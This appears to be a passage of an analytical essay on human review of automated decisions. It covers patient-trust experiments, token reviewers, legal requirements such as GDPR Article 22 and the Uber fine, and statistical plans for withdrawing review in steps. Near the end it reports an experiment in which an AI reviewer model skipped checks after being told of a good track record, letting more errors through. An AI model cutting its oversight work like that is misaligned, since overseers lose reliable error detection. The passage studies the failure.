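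| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Percentage points added to the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | 11.1 |
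| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 |

Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed a similar pattern. Performance mattered most, which favors early withdrawal, but improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the clinician did. If the effects add up, people would on average prefer an AI at a general practitioner's level with a clinician in the room to a better-than-specialist AI without one. On the same assumption, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification together would more than make up for the clinician's absence. These comparisons are rough, because the study estimated each feature's average effect and did not test particular combinations. Real patients also seldom know how an AI compares with a specialist.

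Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, used a similar method with 340 US patients and an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The patients compared pairs of product labels. A statement that their own health care provider had verified the results made them 15.5 percentage points more likely to trust the device and 17.9 points more likely to accept it.

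*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found no benefit from telling people that a doctor was involved alongside an AI. Participants read identical written answers to medical questions, attributed to a doctor, an AI system or both. In the first study, 1,050 people rated the doctor's answers as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and more reliable than the joint answers by 0.29. The second study found the same pattern among 1,230 people representative of the UK population, even though one group was told that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers. People were also less willing to follow AI advice than a doctor's, by at least 0.31, whether or not they were told a doctor had reviewed it.

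The first study had enough participants to rule out a benefit much above 0.15 from the doctor's involvement, but not a smaller one. On these results, a clinic loses trust when it brings in the AI and loses little or no more when it removes the doctor, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the first premise.

The results may differ because the researchers asked in different ways. Bracic and colleagues showed participants two visits side by side, which made the presence or absence of a clinician hard to miss. In the Reis experiments, each participant saw only one source. Zhu and colleagues tried both methods on the same people. When participants rated labels one at a time, the effect of provider oversight on trust was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio for a higher rating 1.21, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.55), but oversight still increased their intention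 to use the device (odds ratio 1.47, 1.12 to 1.94). Oversight also made the label more credible to participants, and the analysis adjusted for credibility, so it may understate the effect on trust.

Patients usually meet one arrangement at a time, so the single ratings are more realistic for a new service. But a patient who has been renewing tablets under a doctor's review, and then hears that the review has ended, can compare two arrangements, as can anyone who reads a headline about the change. Removing a reviewer could therefore reduce trust more than never having had one, though none of these experiments removed a reviewer.

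Wording may also matter. Aoki's message assured people that humans were still in the loop, while a label such as "human + AI" leaves unclear who is in charge. Reis and colleagues think the framing of the AI's role could be pivotal.

Trust also depends on the task. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe a forecasting experiment by Kennedy and colleagues that included predicting which offenders would commit another crime. People gave more weight to an algorithm than to experts, though they still seemed to prefer having a trained human involved. Aoki found that Japanese citizens trusted government chatbots less on parental support than on sorting waste. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment published in 2026, found that people rated advice from a nurse only modestly above the same advice from AI, and that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than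 its source.

### What the AI does to the doctor's standing

A doctor may lend credibility to software but lose some of their own by using it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) had 1,276 adults rate a doctor. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned and 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Even a doctor who used AI only for administrative work scored lower on both than one described without mention of AI.

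*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, a randomised experiment from 2025, found that mentioning a doctor's use of AI reduced trust in the doctor. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly rejected AI. The loss was consistent across age, gender, education and political party.

These results suggest that the plan to have doctors vouch for a system until patients get used to it may leave the doctors less trusted than before. They will still need that trust for the patients whose care the software can't handle. However, both experiments used descriptions of doctors the participants had never met. Someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years may react differently, and the argument from access points relies on that kind of established relationship.

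### When the user is the human in the loop

Operators have a different reason to want a human involved, because they are the ones who would be involved. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could change it first.

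Participants who couldn't adjust the model's estimates chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the estimates raised that by 7 percentage points and raised confidence in the submitted predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. But the predictions got slightly worse, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, where changes could have helped most, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors.

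Use rose from 66% to 73%, a relative increase of about 11%. If the same increase applied to the system whose accuracy fell from 99% to 96.4% under review, it would justify having a reviewer only if people who didn't use the system were right less than about 72% of the time. The comparison is loose, since nobody in the experiment was choosing between the model and going without help. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between uptake and accuracy will depend on how reliable the software is and how much expertise the person monitoring it has.

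Even a little control may make people more willing to accept automated decisions. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites an earlier experiment in which people became less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its results, even minimally. An agency could let caseworkers change a risk score by only a few points. This would limit how much accuracy they could lose, but also how far they could correct a serious error.

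This is weak evidence about patients or claimants, since accepting an algorithm because a stranger can overrule it is different from choosing one because you can overrule it yourself.

### Whether the human carries people through

For the second premise to hold, a visible human must do more than raise patients' initial ratings. Patients have to gain experience of the system, come to trust the software as well as the doctor through that experience, and keep that trust once the doctor has gone.

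The closest evidence is a comparison between groups in the smartwatch study. Provider oversight raised trust by 19.3 points among people who were at most somewhat familiar with AI, and by 11.3 among those who were very or extremely familiar. The gap was wider for acceptance of the device, at 25.3 points against 9.6. One would expect this pattern if people need the human less as they learn. But Zhu and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and people who know a lot about AI may have been comfortable with it from the start. Their familiarity was also with AI in general, not with this device. A direct test would follow the same patients from reviewed decisions to unreviewed ones.

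*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* describes a workshop in which one person with Parkinson's disease predicted that they would trust AI decisions more as the decisions became more accurate over time. The same person said that people tend to trust a human professional more.

Full review also makes it harder for affected people to learn what the software can do on its own, because they see its decisions only after a person has corrected them. Suppose medical software is right 95% of the time, and a careful doctor fixes four in five of its mistakes without adding any. Patients then receive decisions that are 99% right. If the doctor stops reviewing after a year, errors become five times as common, but patients have only experienced the software and the doctor working together. Some may have given the doctor all the credit, while others will have learned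 to trust the software more than they should.

An organisation can reduce this problem by publishing how often its reviewers changed the software's decisions, and why. Utah's figures on how often doctors agreed with the renewal software are a start. But few patients will read them, and most have had too few decisions made about them to judge the software from experience. If they rely on whether its advice seems intuitive, they may trust it less when the advice is correct but surprising.

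The temporary human role could easily become permanent if "until trust is established" means until people stop wanting a human there. In the smartwatch study, even the people who knew AI best were more likely to trust a device whose results a provider had verified. Sele and Chugunova asked their participants, who were generally positive about algorithms, whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, and half chose more than 85.

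Keeping a human reviewer until trust is established is workable only if people could reach the threshold for trust. A clinic might show patients the software's record, ask whether they would accept their next renewal without a doctor's check, and withdraw review once an agreed share said yes. It could also withdraw review first for the patients who had agreed.

### Trust that nobody has earned

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by the psychologist Markus Langer and co-authors Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, makes the main objection. It imagines two hospitals that use the same software, DocBot, to write treatment plans. One automates the plans fully and the other has doctors review them. Most readers will probably trust the second hospital more. But if its doctors can't tell which of DocBot's diagnoses are wrong, its patients trust it more without getting more accurate diagnoses.

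Patients might wrongly assume not only that the plan is accurate, but also that the doctor can explain or change it. The doctor may understand the plan no better than they do, and the hospital may not let the doctor change it. A human who changes nothing can in this way lead people to trust a system more and use it more widely, without making it any better.

The survey about the rash somewhat supports this worry. Respondents knew only that a clinician would be present during the visit, not whether the clinician would examine the rash or could reject the AI's diagnosis. Yet the clinician's presence mattered as much to them as having an AI that performed as well as a general practitioner.

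However, the objection holds only if a visible human raises trust, since otherwise there is no unearned trust to worry about. Langer, Baum and Laux say there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI. They cite two sources for people being more comfortable with a human involved, one of which is a 2024 paper by Reis and colleagues. That paper found that people trusted a doctor more than AI, but did not find that they trusted AI more when a doctor supervised it. The studies by Aoki, Bracic and Zhu support the point better.

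A defender of the transitional role could reply that the trust may be deserved anyway. If the software is right 99% of the time, a patient who trusts it because of a powerless doctor has reached roughly the right level of trust for the wrong reason, and is better off than one who refuses a good system. But if an update makes the software worse, patients whose trust rests on the doctor have no reason to trust it less, and the doctor isn't catching the new errors.

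### Whether a temporary human can be honest

Keeping a human reviewer during the transition is honest as long as the reviewer has a real job to do. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor can stop any renewal, and a company can truthfully tell patients so. Later, the software's record may already be good, and the organisation may keep the reviewer only because people like having one. It would then be misleading to tell patients that a doctor is checking their renewals for safety, but telling them that the doctor is there to make them feel better might make the doctor's presence less reassuring.

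One solution is to give the person different, useful work. According to Langer, Baum and Laux, patients value human involvement partly because they expect to be able to ask for an explanation or argue with a decision. A pharmacist or nurse could answer questions about automated renewals and pass complaints to someone with the power to act on them, without pretending to check every case. This role is closer to that of Giddens's cabin crew than to that of a reviewing doctor. It is uncertain whether it would reassure people as much as a reviewer does, because the experiments mostly tested a clinician's presence or approval.

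An honest transition would also go straight from manifest humanity to full automation, with an announcement when the change happens. Patients would know from the start that human review was temporary and what would end it, so they could object before the reviewer was removed. They would lose some of the comfort that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues had in mind, since a skeuomorph is appealing partly because people needn't notice that anything has changed.

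Every answer in the Reis experiments was ChatGPT output that a physician had edited, so only the joint label was accurate. Experimenters who conceal things have to disclose them afterward, and the researchers told participants the purpose of the study at the end. A clinic with a token reviewer has no set point at which it tells patients, and they find out in other ways.

Some customers learn from the press whether a person or a machine is doing the work. In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make bookings, with a voice realistic enough to pass for a person. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that the system would identify itself. A year later, Google admitted to the *New York Times* that about a quarter of Duplex calls had started with a human caller. Expensify's customers were dismayed to learn in 2017 that people had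 been reading their receipts. Both companies faced complaints that they had misled people about who was doing the work, but the cases don't show how much trust either lost or for how long. Expensify's customers were also upset about privacy, a concern that would not apply to a patient who learned that a doctor had *not* read their file.

Other people find out that the human reviewer is powerless when they try to appeal. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the powerless clerk a "bait-and-switch", because the clerk calms people's concerns without offering any real way to appeal. Someone whose renewal goes through will probably never learn this, but someone whose renewal is wrongly refused will ring up, ask for the doctor and discover that the doctor can't change the decision. So the first people to learn that the oversight was token will probably be those the system has already failed, who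 have the most reason to tell others.

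## The case for a permanent human role

Some patients who call about a refused renewal may have been refused by mistake and want the decision reversed. Others may have been refused correctly but still want to hear the reason, explain why their case is unusual or ask for an exception. Better software would reduce mistaken refusals, but it wouldn't give this second group a person to persuade.

Defenders of a permanent human role argue that people give reasons, hear appeals, show mercy and answer for the outcome, and that a low error rate can't replace any of these. Their case would still apply if everyone came to trust the software, because it doesn't depend on how patients feel about it.

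### Nine jobs for a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. They complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely specify what the human is for, so nobody can tell whether the requirement has worked. Most of the nine roles have little to do with accuracy, though they don't sort the roles by whether better software would make them unnecessary.

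| Role | What the person does | Would a more accurate system remove the need? | Must it happen before the decision takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, allows for unusual circumstances, counters bias | Mostly for errors, less so for the rest | Yes, if the harm can't be undone |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | No, though failures may be rarer | No, but someone must be ready |
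| Justificatory | Gives reasons | Not unless it can also explain itself | No |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person as more than a data record | No | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | No | Only if they answer for that particular decision |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks | No | No |
| Friction | Slows the system down | No | Yes |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | No | No |
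| Interface | Helps people use the system | No, but a simpler system might | Sometimes |

The corrective role includes fixing errors in individual cases, even when the software is accurate overall. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be right for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can correct it. A better questionnaire could also give the software this information, so the example supports keeping a doctor only while the doctor knows things that the software doesn't.

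Bias is harder to fix, because software can get better at matching past decisions and still repeat whatever was unfair about them. But a reviewer who sees one case at a time would struggle to notice a pattern across thousands, and an audit would probably find it sooner.

To give reasons for a decision, a person needs some insight into how the system reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, no power to change it. Without that insight, the person can only make up a reason afterwards. Crootof and colleagues also cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI had contributed to it. But it mattered far more whether someone had collected the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it. A welfare agency might therefore gain more legitimacy by asking claimants for the facts itself than by adding an official at the end of the process.

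A claimant who disagrees with the reasons for a decision needs a person they can persuade. Software can recalculate from a corrected income figure, but unless the software's designers foresaw the argument, it is less useful to a claimant who argues that the rule makes no sense in their case.

The argument from dignity has two versions. In the strong version, letting software alone make an important decision about a person reduces them to their data, however accurate the result. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this objection "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because they can consider the person's circumstances or let the person contest the decision. Neither version gives much support for keeping a reviewer who approves everything.

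The "warm body" role protects the worker instead of the person affected by the decision. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals often defend their jobs by claiming they are needed to catch errors. They cite the American Medical Association's preference for "augmented intelligence" as an example of a profession protecting its place. An employer can test the claim about errors by measuring c and h. Whether to preserve the work for its own sake is a separate question, and the patients who would receive a worse service should have a say in it.

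### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that the claim that people catch errors machines miss will get weaker as technology improves. They instead defend human judgment on the grounds that, in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror and a defendant in a theft trial could one day swap roles. Jurors who know this have reason to think "there but for the grace of god", and their verdict becomes a form of self-rule. Software isn't open to judgment in this way because it can't be sent to prison, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

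They later argued in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that this reversibility encourages mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program could shorten sentences whenever certain facts were present, but it would only be applying another rule, whereas a merciful judge imposes less punishment than the rules allow.

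American sentencing offers some support for keeping a permanent human role. Lawmakers introduced mandatory sentencing rules partly to limit judges' biases, and the Supreme Court later gave federal judges much of their discretion back. According to research that Crootof and colleagues cite, judges who ignore the guidelines almost always impose sentences below the recommended range. But discretion can also make judges harsher for bad reasons. Another study they cite found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game.

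Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep some human judgment even if machines became better in every practical respect, which could lead to more wrongful convictions. If juries wrongly convicted 30 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and software would convict only 10, keeping the jury would mean 20 more wrongful convictions. A court could reduce that number by letting the software block a conviction but never impose one. Jurors would keep their power to acquit, and an innocent defendant would be convicted only if both the jury and the software were wrong, though more guilty defendants would go free.

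Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve without it. If the goal is to stop people from imposing burdens they will never face, for instance, it might be enough for the legislators who wrote the AI judge's rules to live under them. This reply is less persuasive about mercy, since those legislators would never meet the defendant.

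The argument is also much stronger for some decisions than for others. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Crootof and colleagues give dignity and reasons great weight in sentencing but little in predicting which sewers need maintenance. Renewing a prescription for allergy tablets involves no judgment of the patient's conduct, so it is hard to see why only someone who could need the same tablets should approve it.

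### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone, however accurate the software is, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

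In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. France's regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, explained in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these counted as automated decisions because no human took part, and that they significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver can't earn. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation.

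The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and the authority says it has stopped. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*).

Having a person take part isn't enough either. In a separate case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that it had a human in the loop, finding that the reviews were only symbolic (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

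The Dutch authority has tried to define meaningful human involvement. Its advice on Article 22, published online by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), requires the official handling a case to know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The authority's draft guidance from March 2025, reported by PPC Land, added that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted.

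Hennis suggests that reviewers should depart from the software's proposals often enough to prove that they can. This test is risky when the software is accurate. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule only 1% of its decisions. If a company set a higher target to satisfy a regulator, its reviewers would have to overrule correct decisions to meet it. Planting known errors would be a better way to show that reviewers can and do overrule the software.

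Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which full automation is allowed, even when a human could have made the decision. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. The current Article 22 applies until the two agree on a text.

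The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must then assign someone with the "competence, training, and authority" to oversee it (McClune, 2026, *AI's human in the loop means you*). But Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, so an organisation could comply by reviewing a sample of outputs if the risks were low enough. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

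These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Crootof and colleagues examined a draft of the Act and thought its oversight rule mixed corrective and dignitary aims. A company can measure whether its overseers catch errors, but it has no obvious way to measure whether they protect dignity.

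Britain has loosened its limits. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can leave most significant decisions to software alone. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, so they would cover a British version of Utah's renewal service. But a company that deactivated drivers over low ratings could generally do so without prior human review if it offered the required safeguards.

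### Appeal instead of prior review

The British approach fits a common reply to the case for a permanent human role, which is that a person can wait until after the decision to give reasons, hear the other side, make an exception and answer for the result. A person may do these things better then, because someone who appeals brings facts the software may never have had, much as staff on the Allegheny County hotline knew things from the call that weren't in the score.

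Appeals also give the reviewer a higher share of cases with real mistakes. The hypothetical reviewer who checked all 1,000 decisions from a system that was right 99% of the time fixed 4 mistakes but wrongly changed about 30 correct decisions. Now suppose the reviewer hears only appeals, which come from six of the ten people with wrong decisions and 5% of the 990 with correct ones. The reviewer sees about 56 cases and, at the same rates, fixes two or three mistakes and wrongly changes one or two correct decisions. More than one appeal in ten involves a real mistake, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert.

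But four of the ten people with wrong decisions get no help, and they may be the ones least able to complain. PPC Land reported a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. People also rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. A patient whose dangerous renewal is approved has no reason to object, so appeals can correct wrongful refusals but leave most wrongful approvals in place.

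Delay is also a problem. Uber's drivers lost their income as soon as the software blocked them, and winning an appeal weeks later wouldn't pay the rent on time. For low ratings, a company could give drivers notice and a chance to respond before deactivating them. If it suspected fraud, it might not want to wait, so having a person review the decision before deactivation is more useful in those cases.

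### The reviewer as a place to put the blame

The accountability role can leave a person taking the blame for an automated system they have little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built or bought it.

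Crootof and colleagues describe the August 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer *USS John McCain* and another vessel, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain was using it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The crew accidentally transferred steering to another station, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

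Reviewers can be blamed whether they follow software or overrule it. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to overrule it for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, cited by Crootof and colleagues, expect malpractice law to add to the pressure on doctors. Once software is good enough, following it may become the standard of care, and a doctor who overrules it and is wrong could be liable. A reviewer who follows a bad recommendation may still be blamed for the software's mistake.

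Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Few reviewers who handle hundreds of cases a day would meet this standard. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view of British and EU law and warns against "scapegoating" people for failures that were often outside their control. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to the people who design and supply AI products. Somebody would still answer for the outcome, but not necessarily someone who reviews individual decisions.

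### Checking the people who check

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the DocBot example, proposes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that we keep human oversight but assume the overseers will fail. Laux starts from evidence like Green's that people are unreliable overseers. Democracies have long had a similar problem with officials, and they handle it with elections, courts and limited terms of office instead of hoping to find trustworthy people. Laux would similarly require overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and have limited powers. Their work would also be transparent and open to challenge in court.

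At a company like Uber, two employees might have to agree on a driver's deactivation and write down their reasons. They would rotate out of the job after some months, and the driver could appeal their decision to someone outside the company. Deciding in pairs might also help employees build the expertise they need for oversight. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop this expertise by working with each other, and that AI tools may discourage them from asking colleagues for advice.

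Laux's principles come from democratic theory, and some of them could backfire. Two reviewers can be as complacent as one, especially if each assumes the other has read the file. Frequent rotation would remove people just as they were learning where the software goes wrong. But the proposal gives affected people something to rely on besides a reassuring doctor or clerk. A driver who distrusts both the software and the reviewer could still reasonably trust the arrangement if the reviewer has to publish reasons and someone independent can overturn the decision.

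## Reducing review in steps that can be reversed

Under staged withdrawal, an organisation reduces human review as good results accumulate and restores it when errors appear. The error rate determines how much review continues, so nobody has to decide in advance how reliable the software is, and patients and customers don't have to feel ready for the change.

Some engineers already expect to work this way. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One of them, a consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies, wanted people in the loop at the start. He said that once the companies had built up confidence in a system, they could see how to "incrementally release the human", but he didn't say how much confidence would be enough.

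*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a four-stage procedure for increasing the autonomy of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. An agent would start by advising people and end by acting alone under rules that people set. A human authority would have to explicitly approve and document each increase in autonomy, and people would keep making spot checks afterwards. Risky actions such as large payments would still trigger human review, and the system would hand control back to people if it detected an anomaly.

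Cheng and colleagues want "measurable improvements" before each step but don't say what to measure or how many cases to count, so an approver could sign off after ten good results. *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that rewrites code unprompted, lists what evidence developers would need as an open research question. Statistics can answer part of that question.

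### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check n independent cases and find no errors. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits the "rule of three" to a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* By this rule, 300 cases without an error support an error rate below 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a rule that gives an AI agent more freedom after ten clean approvals, a number that somebody "chose rather than derived". Ten cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 26%.

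Even 300 clean cases provide little evidence about rare disasters. Software that made a fatal mistake once in 1,000 cases would have about a 74% chance of getting through 300 without one. To show that such mistakes happen less than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean cases. One of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees designs driver-assistance software with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that the software meets this target would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years of driving day and night for 10,000 cars.

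A low error rate can still add up to many errors. If an agent fails 0.5% of the time and takes 1,000 actions unattended, it will fail about five times on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

When harm is rare, one failure is much more informative than a clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two possibilities, that software causes harm once in 1,000 outputs or once in 2,000. In a test of 520 outputs, finding exactly one harmful output supports the higher rate 1.7 times as strongly as finding none supports the lower rate. If both rates were ten times lower, the failure would be about 26 times as strong as the clean result. This is a good reason to restore review faster than it was cut.

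A clean record also depends on what the organisation counts. If it counts only errors that reached customers, the record may be clean because reviewers caught the errors first. To learn how the software would do without reviewers, the organisation has to count every correction they make. That count still leaves out the errors they miss. If reviewers notice a share c of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after n clean cases rises from 3/n to about 3/(c·n). For example, 300 clean cases from reviewers who notice 40% of errors support an error rate below 2.5%, not 1%.

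### Dodge's sampling plan

The rule of three doesn't say what should happen after review has been cut. Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for factory inspection in 1943 that does:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction f of items, chosen at random. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews the mathematics. If the error rate p is constant, errors are independent and inspectors notice every error they check, the long-run share of items they check is

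F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose software is wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers check every case until 100 in a row are correct, then check one in ten until they find an error and return to full review. Full review lasts about 173 cases on average, because an error often restarts the count before it reaches 100. Spot checking lasts about 1,000 cases on average, of which reviewers check about 100. Over both stages, they check about 273 of every 1,173 cases, or 23%. About nine of the 900 unchecked cases are wrong, so about 0.77% of all outputs go out wrong.

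Checking a random 23% of cases all the time would let through as many errors as Dodge's plan. The plan is useful because nobody has to know the error rate beforehand. With the same settings, reviewers would check about 11% of cases if the software were wrong 0.1% of the time and about 95% if it were wrong 5% of the time. The share of outputs released with errors peaks at about 1.1%, when the software's error rate is about 2%. It falls on either side because better software makes fewer mistakes and reviewers check more of the output from worse software.

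The initial run of cases without errors is weak evidence by itself. By the rule of three, 100 such cases can't rule out an error rate of 3%, and software that fails can repeat the run until it passes. The plan relies mostly on later spot checks, so it never ends review completely.

### When reviewers miss errors

The plan works much worse if reviewers notice only half the errors in the cases they check. Software that is wrong 1% of the time then appears to be wrong 0.5% of the time. Full review lasts about 130 cases and spot checking about 2,000, so the share of cases checked falls from 23% to about 15.5%. The share of outputs that go out wrong rises from 0.77% to about 0.92%. It would have risen to 0.88% even if reviewers had still checked 23% of cases, and the reduced checking accounts for the rest.

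| Software's error rate | Cases checked if reviewers notice every error | Outputs that go out wrong | Cases checked if they notice half | Outputs that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.42% | 12.5% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 23.3% | 0.77% | 15.5% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 45.6% | 1.09% | 23.3% | 1.77% |
| 5% | 94.9% | 0.25% | 58.3% | 3.54% |

With these reviewers, the 1.1% ceiling no longer holds. If the software were wrong 5% of the time, about 14 times as many errors would go out as with perfect reviewers. Inattentive reviewers therefore cause review to be withdrawn sooner, and automation complacency makes inattention more likely after a long clean run. A reviewer who noticed no errors would move any software to spot checks after 100 cases and leave it there.

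Telling reviewers about a good record may also lead them to check less. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was an AI model that could look up each line of a draft before approving it. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was 3%, it made seven fewer lookups on average, and the share of errors that got through rose by 17.5 percentage points. Its instructions said to treat claims about track records as unverified, but they also penalized each lookup, and at a 3% error rate a full check wasn't worth the penalty. Checking less makes sense only if the stated rate is right, though, and the reviewer's job is to find out whether it is.

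Reviewers' mistakes can also keep review going. The hypothetical reviewer who corrected 40% of wrong outputs and made 3% of right ones wrong would make software with a 1% error rate appear to have an error rate of about 3.4%. Under Dodge's plan, this reviewer would check about 77% of cases, and about 3% of outputs would end up wrong, three times as many as with no review. A second person should therefore confirm an error before anyone changes the output or restores full review.

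### Checking the reviewers

An organisation that plants known errors among real cases can estimate how many its reviewers miss and adjust the rule. If they catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Requiring 200 clean cases in a row instead of 100 would bring the share of cases checked back to about 23%. But about 0.88% of outputs would still go out wrong, because reviewers would miss half the errors in the cases they checked, and only better checking would reduce the share they miss.

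Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing reviewers with planted errors when real ones are too rare. They warn that such a test measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error planted. The test also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

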